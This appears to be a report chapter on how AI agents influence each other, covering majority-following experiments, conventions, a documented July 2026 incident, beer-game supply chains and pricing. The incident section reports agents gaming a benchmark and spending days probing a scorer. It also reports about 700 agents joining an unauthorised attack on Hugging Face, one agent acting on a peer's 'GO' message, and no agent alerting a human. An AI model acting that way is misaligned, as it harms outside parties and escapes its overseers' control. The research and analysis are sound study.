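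In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents shared a resource with room for one or two. If each agent flipped a coin weighted to match capacity, three agents with room for one would overload the resource in 25.9 per cent of rounds, and four agents with room for two in 31.3 per cent. The language models overloaded it much more often, in 53.8 per cent of rounds for smaller models and 72.5 per cent for larger ones. Mori and Johnson attribute this to the agents reasoning similarly about a shared history, which synchronises their choices.

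Different incentives may explain part of the gap, however. The coins were weighted to protect the resource, whereas the agents were told to maximise their own payoff. With three agents and room for one, purely self-interested players who chose independently at random would each request access half the time and overload the resource in half the rounds, which is close to the smaller models' result. The larger models' higher figure is harder to explain this way, but Mori and Johnson caution that they did not fully control the comparison between model sizes.

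An operator can make agents repeatable without making them identical. For scheduled jobs, AWS calculates a delay that is always the same for a given machine but differs between machines. This spreads out the load, and any problem recurs in the same pattern, which makes the cause easier to find. Giving each agent its own recorded seed does the same for sampling. If all the agents shared one default seed, those with the same context would make the same choice even at temperature 1. Separate seeds do not remove the swing between 45 and 55 per cent, because it comes from the forecast that all the agents read.

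## How agents in a group adopt each other's behaviour

Agents that see each other's choices or read each other's messages can grow more alike, even if they start out evenly divided. Researchers have measured this effect in very simple experiments since 2024. It also appeared in July 2026, when several hundred agents in an OpenAI evaluation joined an attack on another company after reading about it on a shared message board.

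### Following the majority

Suppose 50 shops each run a purchasing agent, and two wholesalers, North and South, sell the same milk at the same price. Half the agents buy from North and half from South. From time to time, an agent sees a list of the others' choices and chooses again. It gains nothing by matching the others.

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested language models in this situation in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; later version in *Science Advances*, August 2026), with meaningless letters in place of wholesalers. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it the other agents' current choices under random names, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and received no reward. In the prompt, the researchers called the other agents "friends" but did not ask for agreement. Each simulation ended when all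 the agents agreed, or after each had chosen about ten times.

If *N*₊ agents out of *N* support the first option and *N*₋ support the second, the size of the majority is *m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋)/*N*. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the group is evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option roughly follows

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm*)]

The function tanh rises in an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. *β*, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. At *β* = 0 the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and at high values it follows even a narrow majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how atoms in a magnet line up with each other.

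For the 50 shops, the formula gives these probabilities that the next agent chooses North:

| Majority force *β* | 30 of 50 use North | 40 of 50 | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 2 | 69% | 92% | 98.2% |
| 4 | 83% | 99.2% | 99.97% |

With *β* = 0.5, a 60 per cent majority for North leads the next agent to choose North only 55 per cent of the time, so the majority shrinks. With *β* = 2, the next agent chooses North 69 per cent of the time, so the majority grows. A small majority grows only when *β* is above 1, and it then settles where *m* = tanh(*βm*). For *β* = 2, that is about 98 per cent of the group, or 49 of the 50 shops. Chance determines whether the majority is for North or South. Over many repeats, any two agents' choices would have a correlation of about 0.92, even though nothing about the wholesalers favours either one.

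Complete agreement is harder in a large group, because every agent has a small chance of leaving the majority. With *β* = 2 that chance is 1.8 per cent even when all the others agree. If each agent chooses once, about one agent leaves in a group of 50, but about 18 leave in a group of 1,000. The small group will often be unanimous and the large one practically never. De Marzo and colleagues put the threshold at roughly

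*β* = ½ ln *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. That is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Below the threshold, the time needed to reach full agreement grows exponentially with the size of the group.

In most of the models tested, the majority force also weakened as the list of other agents got longer. The models counted entries about as well in long lists as in short ones, so poor counting does not explain the weakening. In one simulation, the researchers started with 150 agents running on Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and split the group whenever it failed to agree. The splitting continued until the groups were small enough to reach agreement, and one group of 25 agents did so quickly.

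Groups of 50 agents running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 simulations. Groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The estimated group size limit for reaching agreement was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed in groups of 1,000, the largest in the study.

These limits are out of date, since all ten models came from 2023 and 2024. Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test usually had higher limits, which suggests that current models could agree in much larger groups. But the trend is based on a handful of models and has exceptions. The GPT-4o version tested was a month newer than the GPT-4 Turbo version, yet its limit was less than a tenth as high. GPT-3.5 Turbo did not fit the formula and sometimes chose against a narrow majority.

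Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 made no substantial difference. The agents probably varied even at low temperature because each saw different random names and a different mixture of choices. Operators should therefore not expect a temperature of 0 to stop a group from drifting towards one option.

The agents had no other reason to agree, so the experiment isolates conformity well but provides little evidence about teamwork. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show only that "a basic ingredient is in place". Real purchasing agents would also have prices, delivery records and their owners' instructions to consider, and any of these could outweigh the majority's influence.

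### Settling on a choice that most agents would reject

Agents can follow a majority even when another option is better. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up preprints by De Marzo and colleagues. The first adapted a 1950s psychology experiment in which people heard others give an obviously wrong answer before saying which line matched another in length. The models answered every question correctly when asked alone, but began to give the wrong answer when told in the prompt that other participants had chosen it. They did so more often when those participants were described as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots".

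The second preprint tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions about subjects such as environmental policy, where the models did have preferences. Groups of 50 agents sometimes settled for a long time on a position that the agents tended to reject individually, because an early majority had happened to adopt it.

Adding a fixed preference of 0.3 to the formula shows how this can happen:

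*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(*βm* + 0.3)]

With *β* = 2, an agent that sees an even split chooses North 65 per cent of the time. But if 95 per cent of the shops already use South, *m* is −0.9 and the same agent chooses North only 5 per cent of the time. A group that starts near an even split will therefore usually end up using North, but if most of the group has switched to South, perhaps during a week when North was closed, it can keep using South long after North reopens.

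A few agents that never change their choice can move a group in the same way. According to Dolan, the researchers added a small number of agents that always supported one position. Once there were enough of them, the other agents adopted that position and kept it after the researchers removed the added agents.

The original formula, without a preference, gives a rough estimate of how many agents must switch to convert the rest. Suppose all 50 shops use North, and then some of their agents switch to South permanently. With *β* = 2, it takes eight such agents to draw the other 42 to South in a typical run. With *β* = 3, it takes 13. Agents that conform more strongly are therefore harder to convert and harder to bring back. Replacing the eight faulty agents would not return the other 42 to North, because they would still see a majority using South.

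An operator can weaken this effect by limiting what the agents see. If each agent chooses before it sees the others' choices, it has no majority to follow. But the others' choices sometimes carry useful information, which the agent then misses. For example, if forty agents leave North in one morning, North may have run out of milk.

### Conventions and committed minorities

In De Marzo's experiment, every agent saw the whole group. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) showed that agents can also reach a shared choice by meeting in pairs, using a method called the naming game. Each agent in a pair tries to propose the same name for something as its partner, without knowing what the partner will propose. It uses its memory of past meetings to guess. Over many meetings, the whole population can come to use one name.

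Purchasing agents could form conventions about which unit to quote prices in, or whether "Friday delivery" means before or after the shop opens. Once most of its partners use a convention, an agent does worse if it doesn't follow it.

The study also found that a population can favour one name even when its agents show no preference individually. A small difference in how agents react to a failed meeting would be enough. Suppose half of a group starts with name A and half with name B, and that when an A-user meets a B-user, the A-user switches with probability 52 per cent and the B-user with probability 48 per cent. Before any meetings, each agent is equally likely to pick A or B, so testing agents individually would reveal no bias. Yet B eventually wins about 69 per cent of the time in a group of 10 and 98 per cent of the time in a group of 50. Luck often outweighs the slight difference in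 a small group, but a larger group needs more meetings to settle on a name, which gives the difference time to accumulate.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments showing that interaction can strengthen the biases of individual models, create new ones or reverse a preference. These effects change with group size, but not in proportion to it, so a test with ten agents may give the wrong idea of what a thousand will do.

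Committed minorities can overturn both majority choices and conventions. The size needed varies across studies of people. In controlled experiments similar to the naming game, about 25 per cent of the group was enough. Some studies of real organisations suggest 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about gender in company leadership, while other studies have linked changes in language and social norms to minorities as small as 0.3 per cent. These figures cannot simply be applied to agents. Even within the 50-shop example, changing *β* from 2 to 3 raised the required minority from 16 to 26 per cent.

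### False reports and private evidence

Conformity is most harmful when agents have to judge whether a report is true. In August 2026, Anthropic published two tests of this, one where agents should have trusted a source less and one where they should have trusted a source more.

In the first test, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not observe the routes itself, but four scripted "scouts" sent it reports on details such as each route's speed. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent had no warning in its instructions that a source might be unreliable, but the reports partly overlapped, so it could in principle identify the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while accuracy for the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62 per cent. Newer models generally did better.

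In the second test, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options and then voted. Anthropic divided the facts so that the evidence all four shared pointed to the worse option. In the example of the shops, all four agents would know the same three advantages of North, and each would know a different one of South's four advantages. North would look better to each agent, even though South has more advantages. The group can find the right answer only if the agents mention their private facts and take each other's into account.

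Groups running on Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85 per cent of 400 discussions, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the difficulty was in pooling the evidence. If a tied vote counts as a failure, four agents that each flipped a coin would succeed 31 per cent of the time, so most of the older models' groups did about as well as random voting.

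More trust in lone reports would help in the second test, where the report is true, and do harm in the first, where it is false. Suppose an agent has a fixed probability *t* of acting on a lone report that contradicts everyone else, whatever the report says. The agent is right with probability *t* when the report is true and 1 − *t* when it is false, so no single value of *t* does well on both. Raising *t* from 0.2 to 0.8, for example, increases its accuracy on true reports from 20 to 80 per cent and reduces its accuracy on false ones from 80 to 20 per cent.

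An agent can do better only if its trust depends on evidence, such as how often the source has been right before. Mythos 5 led in both tests, which suggests that a more capable model can tell the cases apart at least sometimes. However, the tests aren't exact opposites, because a group can fail the second one when an agent never mentions its private fact, and greater trust among the listeners would not fix that.

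Anthropic compares this with human institutions. Courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness, and a good reputation takes time to build and is easy to lose. Agents that meet briefly and keep no records of each other have neither safeguard. A simpler remedy for many business tasks is to make reports checkable. An agent reporting a milk shortage at North could include the refused order's reference, so that other agents can look up the order instead of deciding whether to trust the message.

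### The Hugging Face incident

The largest documented case of agents adopting each other's behaviour began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two accounts of the case appeared on 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Redwood's chief scientist wrote the second with two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, after they spent six days at OpenAI.

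OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden code from a program by using one specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. Many of the tasks had no known solution, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help on an internal service that other agents used. Others found it and replied. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that its models had never solved.

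The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and assumed that an automated scorer would reject any code obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways around this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

Some agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information about the scorer. Early on 11 July one agent announced on the board that it had gained access, and another confirmed it. Within hours, the share of active board users taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent. About 700 agents took part in total. Early on 12 July many runs stopped at once, probably because of an outside process, and the attack faded. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not connect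 its agents with the attack until 20 July.

The 90 per cent figure applies to 533 agents that were already using the message board during this period. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never appeared on the board, and the 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the total. The incident shows how quickly behaviour spread among agents that had found each other, but it doesn't show how an average agent behaved.

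### How behaviour spread on the message board

Redwood Research traced how agents invented and copied one convention. On 9 July an agent set up a personal mailbox, a place on the board where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later a second agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. About eight hours after that, a third agent looked at a new mailbox seven minutes after it was created and set up its own, writing in its reasoning that it would "use this new convention". By 13 July nearly 20,000 messages involved mailboxes.

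Agents also adopted each other's goals. One agent with a large budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and many recipients passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the others useful information. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, noting that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

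Agents sometimes used the same channel to restrain each other. One proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to approve or veto this. Another objected that it would be social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan. A few agents declined to join the attack. Redwood Research found that such objections rarely changed what agents did, and that none of the agents it examined tried to alert a human.

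Communication can also make agents less alike. In an authorised test, Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Separate agents searching assigned parts of the code found only 12 of the flaws that the group running on Mythos Preview found. Agents on the OpenAI board came to share a goal, but they too divided up the work and warned each other against duplicating it.

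### Imitation or shared incentives

The agents had strong reasons of their own to act alike, so the jump from 20 to 90 per cent does not necessarily mean that a majority pulled in the rest, as it did in the wholesaler example. Most ran on the same model, faced the same kind of impossible task and made the same mistaken assumption about the scorer. Once one agent had found a way in, each of the others could have decided separately that the attack might help it, even without knowing how many had joined.

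Redwood Research used an AI system to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning for joining during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
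| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The table favours shared incentives as the explanation, but the investigators had no time to check its labels in detail. The system that assigned the labels ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. An agent's written reasoning also may not show what influenced it. Even the most common reason, the assumption about the scorer, came partly from other agents, because the message board spread it.

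Incentives alone explain some of the behaviour poorly. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for others, which did not improve their scores, though many of them had already concluded that they had almost no chance. One agent wrote that the attack lay outside its task but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it," citing both the impossible task and its peers' behaviour. OpenAI also trains some agents to work in teams, and suggests that this habit may have carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

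Most likely, these causes acted together. The impossible tasks gave many agents the same motive, and the message board let hundreds of agents use what one had discovered. Conformity may have helped some agents override their objections, but the evidence does not show how many would have stayed out without it. An experiment could separate conformity from the other causes by giving agents the same information and varying only how many others they see taking part, but neither investigation ran one. If agents behaved the same regardless of that number, conformity would not be needed to explain their behaviour.

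The remedy depends on why the agents act alike. If they share an incentive, separating them only slows them down, since each may find the same shortcut by itself. OpenAI says it now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help. It is also training them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them, which addresses the "GO" message.

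The incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would behave this way. OpenAI was testing for hacking skill, and most of the agents ran on a research model that it never planned to release. It was not running its reasoning monitor on these evaluations and had not applied its customer safeguards. In later tests on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both figures come from OpenAI, which already knew about the incident when it tuned its monitoring.

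## Ordering agents in supply chains

Agents in a supply chain affect one another even if they never exchange a message, because each agent's orders are the next agent's demand. Small changes in sales at the shop can become large swings in production at the factory, a pattern researchers call the bullwhip effect. Human managers and simple programs produce it too. Language-model agents add another cause, because they may order different amounts on two runs with identical customer purchases.

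### How orders come to swing more than sales

*The Bullwhip Effect*, by Chen, Drezner and colleagues, traces the name to executives at Procter & Gamble, which makes Pampers nappies. Parents bought nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders varied considerably, and the orders that reached the company varied even more.

In an example supply chain, a shop buys milk from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from a distributor and the distributor buys from a factory. The shop normally sells 210 cartons a week. Each week its agent averages the last five weeks' sales and orders enough to bring the stock, including milk already on its way, up to two weeks of average sales. Then the shop sells 220 cartons in one hot week. The average rises by 2 cartons and the target by 4, so the agent orders 224. Five weeks later, the hot week drops out of the average and the agent orders only 206.

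The wholesaler therefore sees a rise of 14 cartons, while the shop saw a rise of 10. If every stage follows the same rule, the wholesaler orders about 20 extra, the distributor orders 27 extra and the factory makes 38 extra. The rule is reasonable and has no random element.

For a general version, let *D*ₜ be the demand in week *t*, *p* the number of weeks in the average and *L* the number of weeks of sales in the target. The order is

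*q*ₜ = (1 + *L*/*p*) *D*ₜ₋₁ − (*L*/*p*) *D*ₜ₋ₚ₋₁

If demand in one week is independent of demand in every other, the variances of the two terms add up, which gives

Var(orders) / Var(demand) ≥ (1 + *L*/*p*)² + (*L*/*p*)² = 1 + 2*L*/*p* + 2*L*²/*p*²

The two sides are equal if the target is only a multiple of average sales, but a shop that also adjusts a safety stock to recent variability can exceed the bound. An order placed at the end of week *t* arrives at the start of week *t* + *L*, so *L* is the delivery time plus one, as Simchi-Levi notes in *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information*. The derivation assumes that a stage can return surplus milk for free, but simulations by Chen and colleagues suggest that this assumption makes little difference.

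With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.12. If each stage forecasts from the orders it receives, the ratios multiply. If every stage forecasts from the shop's sales instead, the formula applies to the sum of the stages' *L* values. The table shows the variance of each stage's orders relative to customer demand. The figures in the middle column are minimums.

| Stage | Sees only the orders it receives | Sees customer demand |
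|---|---|---|
| Shop | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Wholesaler | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 9.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 20.2 | 9.3 |

Sharing sales data therefore reduces the effect but does not eliminate it, as *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain* (2000) showed. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five also helps, lowering the factory's minimum from 20.2 to 2.2, but the agents then take 20 weeks to adjust fully to a lasting change in demand. A shop that never changes its target reorders what it sold, so its orders vary exactly as much as its sales.

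Adding shops does not lower the ratio. Chen and colleagues prove the same bound for the combined orders of many shops relative to their combined sales. If sales at a million shops vary independently from week to week, total sales hardly change in percentage terms, and neither do total orders. But if hot weather raises sales everywhere, each stage of the supply chain amplifies the whole rise.

*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) analyses four causes of distorted orders, one of which is forecasting. Another is batching. A shop that sells 30 cartons of milk a day but orders once a week sends the wholesaler one order for 210 and then nothing for six days. Price changes have a similar effect, since shops stock up during a discount and order little afterwards. The fourth cause is rationing. If the wholesaler divides scarce milk in proportion to orders,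 a shop that needs 60 cartons and expects to get half of what it requests has a reason to order 120. The wholesaler may then mistake the inflated orders for real demand.

### Language models in the beer game

Management students learn about the bullwhip effect from the beer distribution game, a simulation developed in the 1960s. Four players each run one business, either the retailer, the wholesaler, the distributor or the factory, and decide once a week how much to order. They cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees customer demand. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. In the standard version, customers want four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight from then on.

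In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave each of the four roles to a separate agent and ran the game 30 times with each set-up. They compared the costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. In some set-ups, a central program sent every agent the current customer demand, or a fixed budget limited each agent's orders. The table shows the average cost of a 20-week game in simulated dollars.

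| Model | No help | Demand shared | Budget limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | 4,351 | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | 1,608 | 1,596 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | 1,235 | 1,063 |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | 708 | 652 |

Long and colleagues report that the best set-up cut costs by 80 per cent compared with human teams, averaging $652 against $3,207. Four teams with very high costs raised the human average. TheSMedian team of the 11 spent $1,735, and the best set-up still cost 62 per cent less than that, which is a large saving. Without help, GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Maverick did worse than the median team. The researchers excluded a twelfth team as an anomaly because its costs reached $208,920.

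The smallest model in the table ran the supply chain with the lowest costs, so a model's general reputation is a poor guide to how well it will manage stock. It is unclear which model this was, because Long and colleagues call it Qwen-3 4B in their text and Qwen2.5 3B in their list of 20-week costs. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 broke the basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

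The wording of the goal also changed the agents' orders. The researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimise the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, which is nearly the same goal because those are the only costs in the game. GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44 per cent. By the researchers' own figures, the average cost rose by 22 per cent for GPT-5 mini and by 70 per cent for the small Qwen model, and fell by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, although they describe the effect on more advanced models as negligible.

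### The same customers, different orders

Long and colleagues ran a 25-week version of the game 30 times, with the same customer demand, instructions and starting stock each time, to measure how much the results varied.

| Model | Average cost | Standard deviation, as share of average | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
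| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |

The human teams differed even more, with a standard deviation of about 93 per cent of the average in the 20-week game. But each team had different people, while the agents were the same program every time. A firm can keep a manager who has proved steady, but one good run by an agent is weak evidence that the next will be good.

The differences between runs grew along the chain and over time. In a given week, the retailer's orders were nearly the same in every run, the wholesaler's varied more, and the distributor's and factory's varied most. Long and colleagues call this the "agent bullwhip", which they define as a rise, from stage to stage or from week to week, in the variance of a stage's order for a given week across repeated runs. The classical bullwhip effect concerns how orders vary from week to week within a single run.

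To rule out changes in customer demand as the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment with demand fixed at four cases throughout. The orders still spread out in the same pattern. An agent that happens to order two extra cases changes its own stock for the following weeks and gives its supplier a false sign of rising demand.

A simplified model shows how quickly this can build up. Suppose each agent adds a random amount with variance *s*² to its target every week. An agent that aims too high orders more this week and correspondingly less the next, so each random amount affects two orders and contributes 2*s*² to their variance. Each stage also multiplies the variance that reaches it from below by at least a factor *g*. The variance of orders at stage *k* is then at least

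2*s*²(1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*ᵏ⁻¹)

If the agents aim for two weeks of expected demand and their forecasts give the latest week a weight of 20 per cent, *g* is about 1.98. The shop's orders then have a variance of 2*s*², and the factory's have a variance of at least 29*s*². If the shop's orders varied randomly by 2 cartons, the factory's would vary by nearly 8, even though customers bought the same amount every week. Language models may not follow this formula, and Long and colleagues use it only to separate randomness in demand from randomness in decisions.

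Runs still varied substantially when the researchers had each agent generate 10 or 100 answers for every decision and place the most common order. They conclude that the models lack a stable ordering policy and repeat systematic errors, such as overreacting to a backlog or ignoring goods already on their way. Systematic errors explain the poor orders better than they explain the variation, since an error that is always the same would produce identical runs. Near-ties may account for the rest of the variation. If an agent orders 12 cases with a probability of 55 per cent and 16 cases otherwise, 16 still wins a vote of 100 answers about one time in six, and later stages amplify the difference.

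These results qualify the same team's earlier claim in *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous* (Long et al., 2025) that systems using advanced reasoning models "overcame the bullwhip effect".

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, also found amplification in a version of the game where agents had less reason for it, because customers wanted a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each week, with no trend to forecast. Teams of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 agents each played 32 games of 20 weeks. Order variance rose along the chain by 74 to 82 per cent, depending on the model. A simple rule that adjusts orders to recent demand showed no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same game. For a product with steady demand, a simple rule written in ordinary code may therefore serve the shop better than an agent.

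### What to share along the chain

Telling every agent the current customer demand cut costs in the 20-week game for all the models that Long and colleagues tested, from 7 per cent for the small Qwen model to 38 per cent for GPT-4o mini. A five-week demand history with an analysis of volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69 per cent, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Data about stock and goods in transit, which usually help people, brought the agents limited benefits and often made the bullwhip effect worse.

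Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for stock data. When each agent could see the other stages' stock and backlog, the median variance of orders fell by 10 to 41 per cent, depending on the model, and the reduction was statistically significant for all four models.

This may be because Jiang and colleagues used steady random demand and prompted the agents to reason step by step, whereas demand in the other experiment doubled without warning. The two teams also emphasise different results. Lower variance in orders does not guarantee lower costs, since an agent that orders too little every week has steady orders but an expensive backlog. A firm would have to test its own agents with its own data and compare both variance and cost.

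Even if sales data correct a supplier's forecast, an agent can still read that forecast differently from one run to the next. Reducing this variation requires limiting the agents' orders or changing the model.

### Spending limits and training

With a spending limit, an agent that has run out of stock and tries to order a huge amount can buy only what its remaining budget allows, so its supplier receives a smaller order. In the 25-week game, Long and colleagues limited spending to twice the total customer demand. For Qwen-3 4B, this reduced the average cost by 22 per cent and the cost of the most expensive run by 45 per cent. The standard deviation fell from 26 to 12 per cent of the average.

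The researchers knew the total demand in advance. The owner of a real shop does not, so it is hard to set a limit on orders that is tight enough to prevent excessive orders but doesn't leave the shelves empty when demand really doubles. An owner can also set an alarm on the ratio of the variance of orders to the variance of sales.

Training the model worked better still. Long and colleagues had Qwen-3 4B play many games with different random demand, then compared the results within each group of games. Training made the model more likely to repeat decisions that led to lower costs than the group's average, and less likely to repeat those that led to higher costs. They then tested the model on the standard game, where demand jumps from four cases to eight. The average cost fell from $1,585 to $952, the standard deviation from 26 to 13 per cent of the average, and the most expensive run from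 $2,847 to $1,353. No order in the 30 runs reached 100 cases.

This version trained one shared model on the experience of all four stages. When the researchers instead trained a separate model for each stage, using only that stage's costs, the supply chain performed worse than with no training. They conclude that effective training depends on access to costs across the whole chain.

Their experiment does not fully support that conclusion. They tried four kinds of reward for the shared model. The most successful, which they used for the main results, judged each order only by the later costs of the agent that placed it, and the separate models also learned from their own costs. The clear difference was that the shared model learned from all four positions, and so from more varied experience. If that is the reason, independent companies might benefit from a model trained on games or on pooled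 records, without revealing their current costs to each other. The companies would still have to agree to use it, which is much easier for a chain that owns its shops and warehouses.

### Shared news and negotiation

Each of these experiments has only one retailer, so none shows what happens when many shops react to the same news. Suppose 1,000 shops each sell 30 cartons of milk a day, and a news report predicts a shortage. If every agent raises its reserve from one day of sales to four, each orders 90 extra cartons, and the wholesaler receives orders for 90,000 more than usual. Once the shops have their reserves, orders fall just as sharply.

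Even a false report of a milk shortage can cause a real one, because the agents' extra orders can empty the wholesaler's warehouse. Rationing then gives every shop a reason to exaggerate how much it needs. Human managers read the same news and can panic too, but they are likely to read it at different times and draw different conclusions. As with the weather forecast earlier, even a modest tendency shared by the agents outweighs a lot of independent variation. Spreading the orders over the morning would protect the wholesaler's server but not its stock. The wholesaler can remove the reason to exaggerate by dividing scarce milk according to past sales instead of current orders.

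Negotiation between neighbouring agents could dampen the swings, since a supplier's agent can question an unusual order before passing it on. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (2024) describes an experiment in which language-model agents discussed order quantities with their neighbours for this purpose. The buyer's agent, which opened the conversation, tended to be "stubborn", while the supplier's agent was mostly "suggestible". The prompts, the information the agents had already shared and which agent delivered the message all had a large effect.

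A supplier's agent that is easily persuaded offers little protection against a shop's mistakes. If the shop's agent misreads its records and asks for 138 cartons, a supplier's agent that gives way will pass the mistake on to the distributor, and two companies will appear to have approved the order. As with the lone reports discussed earlier, the supplier's agent needs evidence it can check, in this case the shop's actual sales.

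### How much the agents decide alone

Commercial use is mostly narrower than these simulations. According to Long and colleagues, most applications of language models in supply chains have so far used a single model for one task, such as forecasting demand or deciding when to restock. The Walmart procurement agents mentioned earlier negotiate with human suppliers, so they do not form a chain of agents either.

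Vendors' descriptions can leave it unclear which decisions the software makes and which it leaves to employees. SAP, which sells business software, claims in its marketing that AI within a company's ordinary workflows can detect changes, "recommend actions" and coordinate responses. If the software only recommends an order, an employee can still stop it, but coordinating a response could mean anything from sending a warning to placing the order. A buyer would need to know which orders the system can place without approval, and up to what amount.

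Some evidence favours keeping people involved. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a classroom experiment in which participants managed stock with recommendations from a language model. On average, people and AI together earned higher profits than either did alone. The paper also includes a test collection of more than 1,000 inventory problems, with shifts in demand, seasonal patterns and uncertain delivery times.

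*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) pairs a language model with a formal solver, a conventional program that calculates the best order from stated costs and demand. The paper reports that this cut costs by 26.8 per cent when deliveries took one day and 33.8 per cent when they took seven. The reduction was larger with the longer delivery time because there were more goods in transit to keep track of, and people and language models tend to neglect such goods in the beer game. For the milk shop, the model could read the owner's note about the August holiday and ask how it affects deliveries, while the solver calculates the number of cartons. Given the same figures and a fixed method, the solver should return the same order every time, so the remaining variation would come from how the model turns the owner's words into figures.

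## Pricing, shopping and service agents in consumer markets

In consumer markets, agents can act for both sellers and buyers. A seller's agent sets a price, and buyers' agents search the offers and choose. The seller's agent then uses the resulting sales to set its next price, while rival sellers' agents react to the first price. In experiments, sellers' agents have often kept prices high without being instructed to, and buyers' agents have often taken the first offer that arrived. Nearly all of the evidence comes from simulated markets.

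### Why prices should fall towards cost

Economists study price setting with a game named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Two shops buy identical milk at £1 a carton. Each of 100 customers buys one carton from the cheaper shop, and they split evenly if the prices are equal. If both shops charge £1.50, each earns £25. A shop that cuts its price to £1.49 sells all 100 cartons and earns £49. The other shop then has a reason to charge £1.48, and the cuts continue until the price is about £1.01, where a further cut would leave no profit. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither shop can gain by changing only its own price.

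Most products are not identical, so some customers stay with a slightly dearer seller. Researchers often model this by giving seller *i* the following share of customers:

*q*ᵢ = exp((*a* − *p*ᵢ)/*μ*) / [exp(*a*₀/*μ*) + Σⱼ exp((*a* − *p*ⱼ)/*μ*)]

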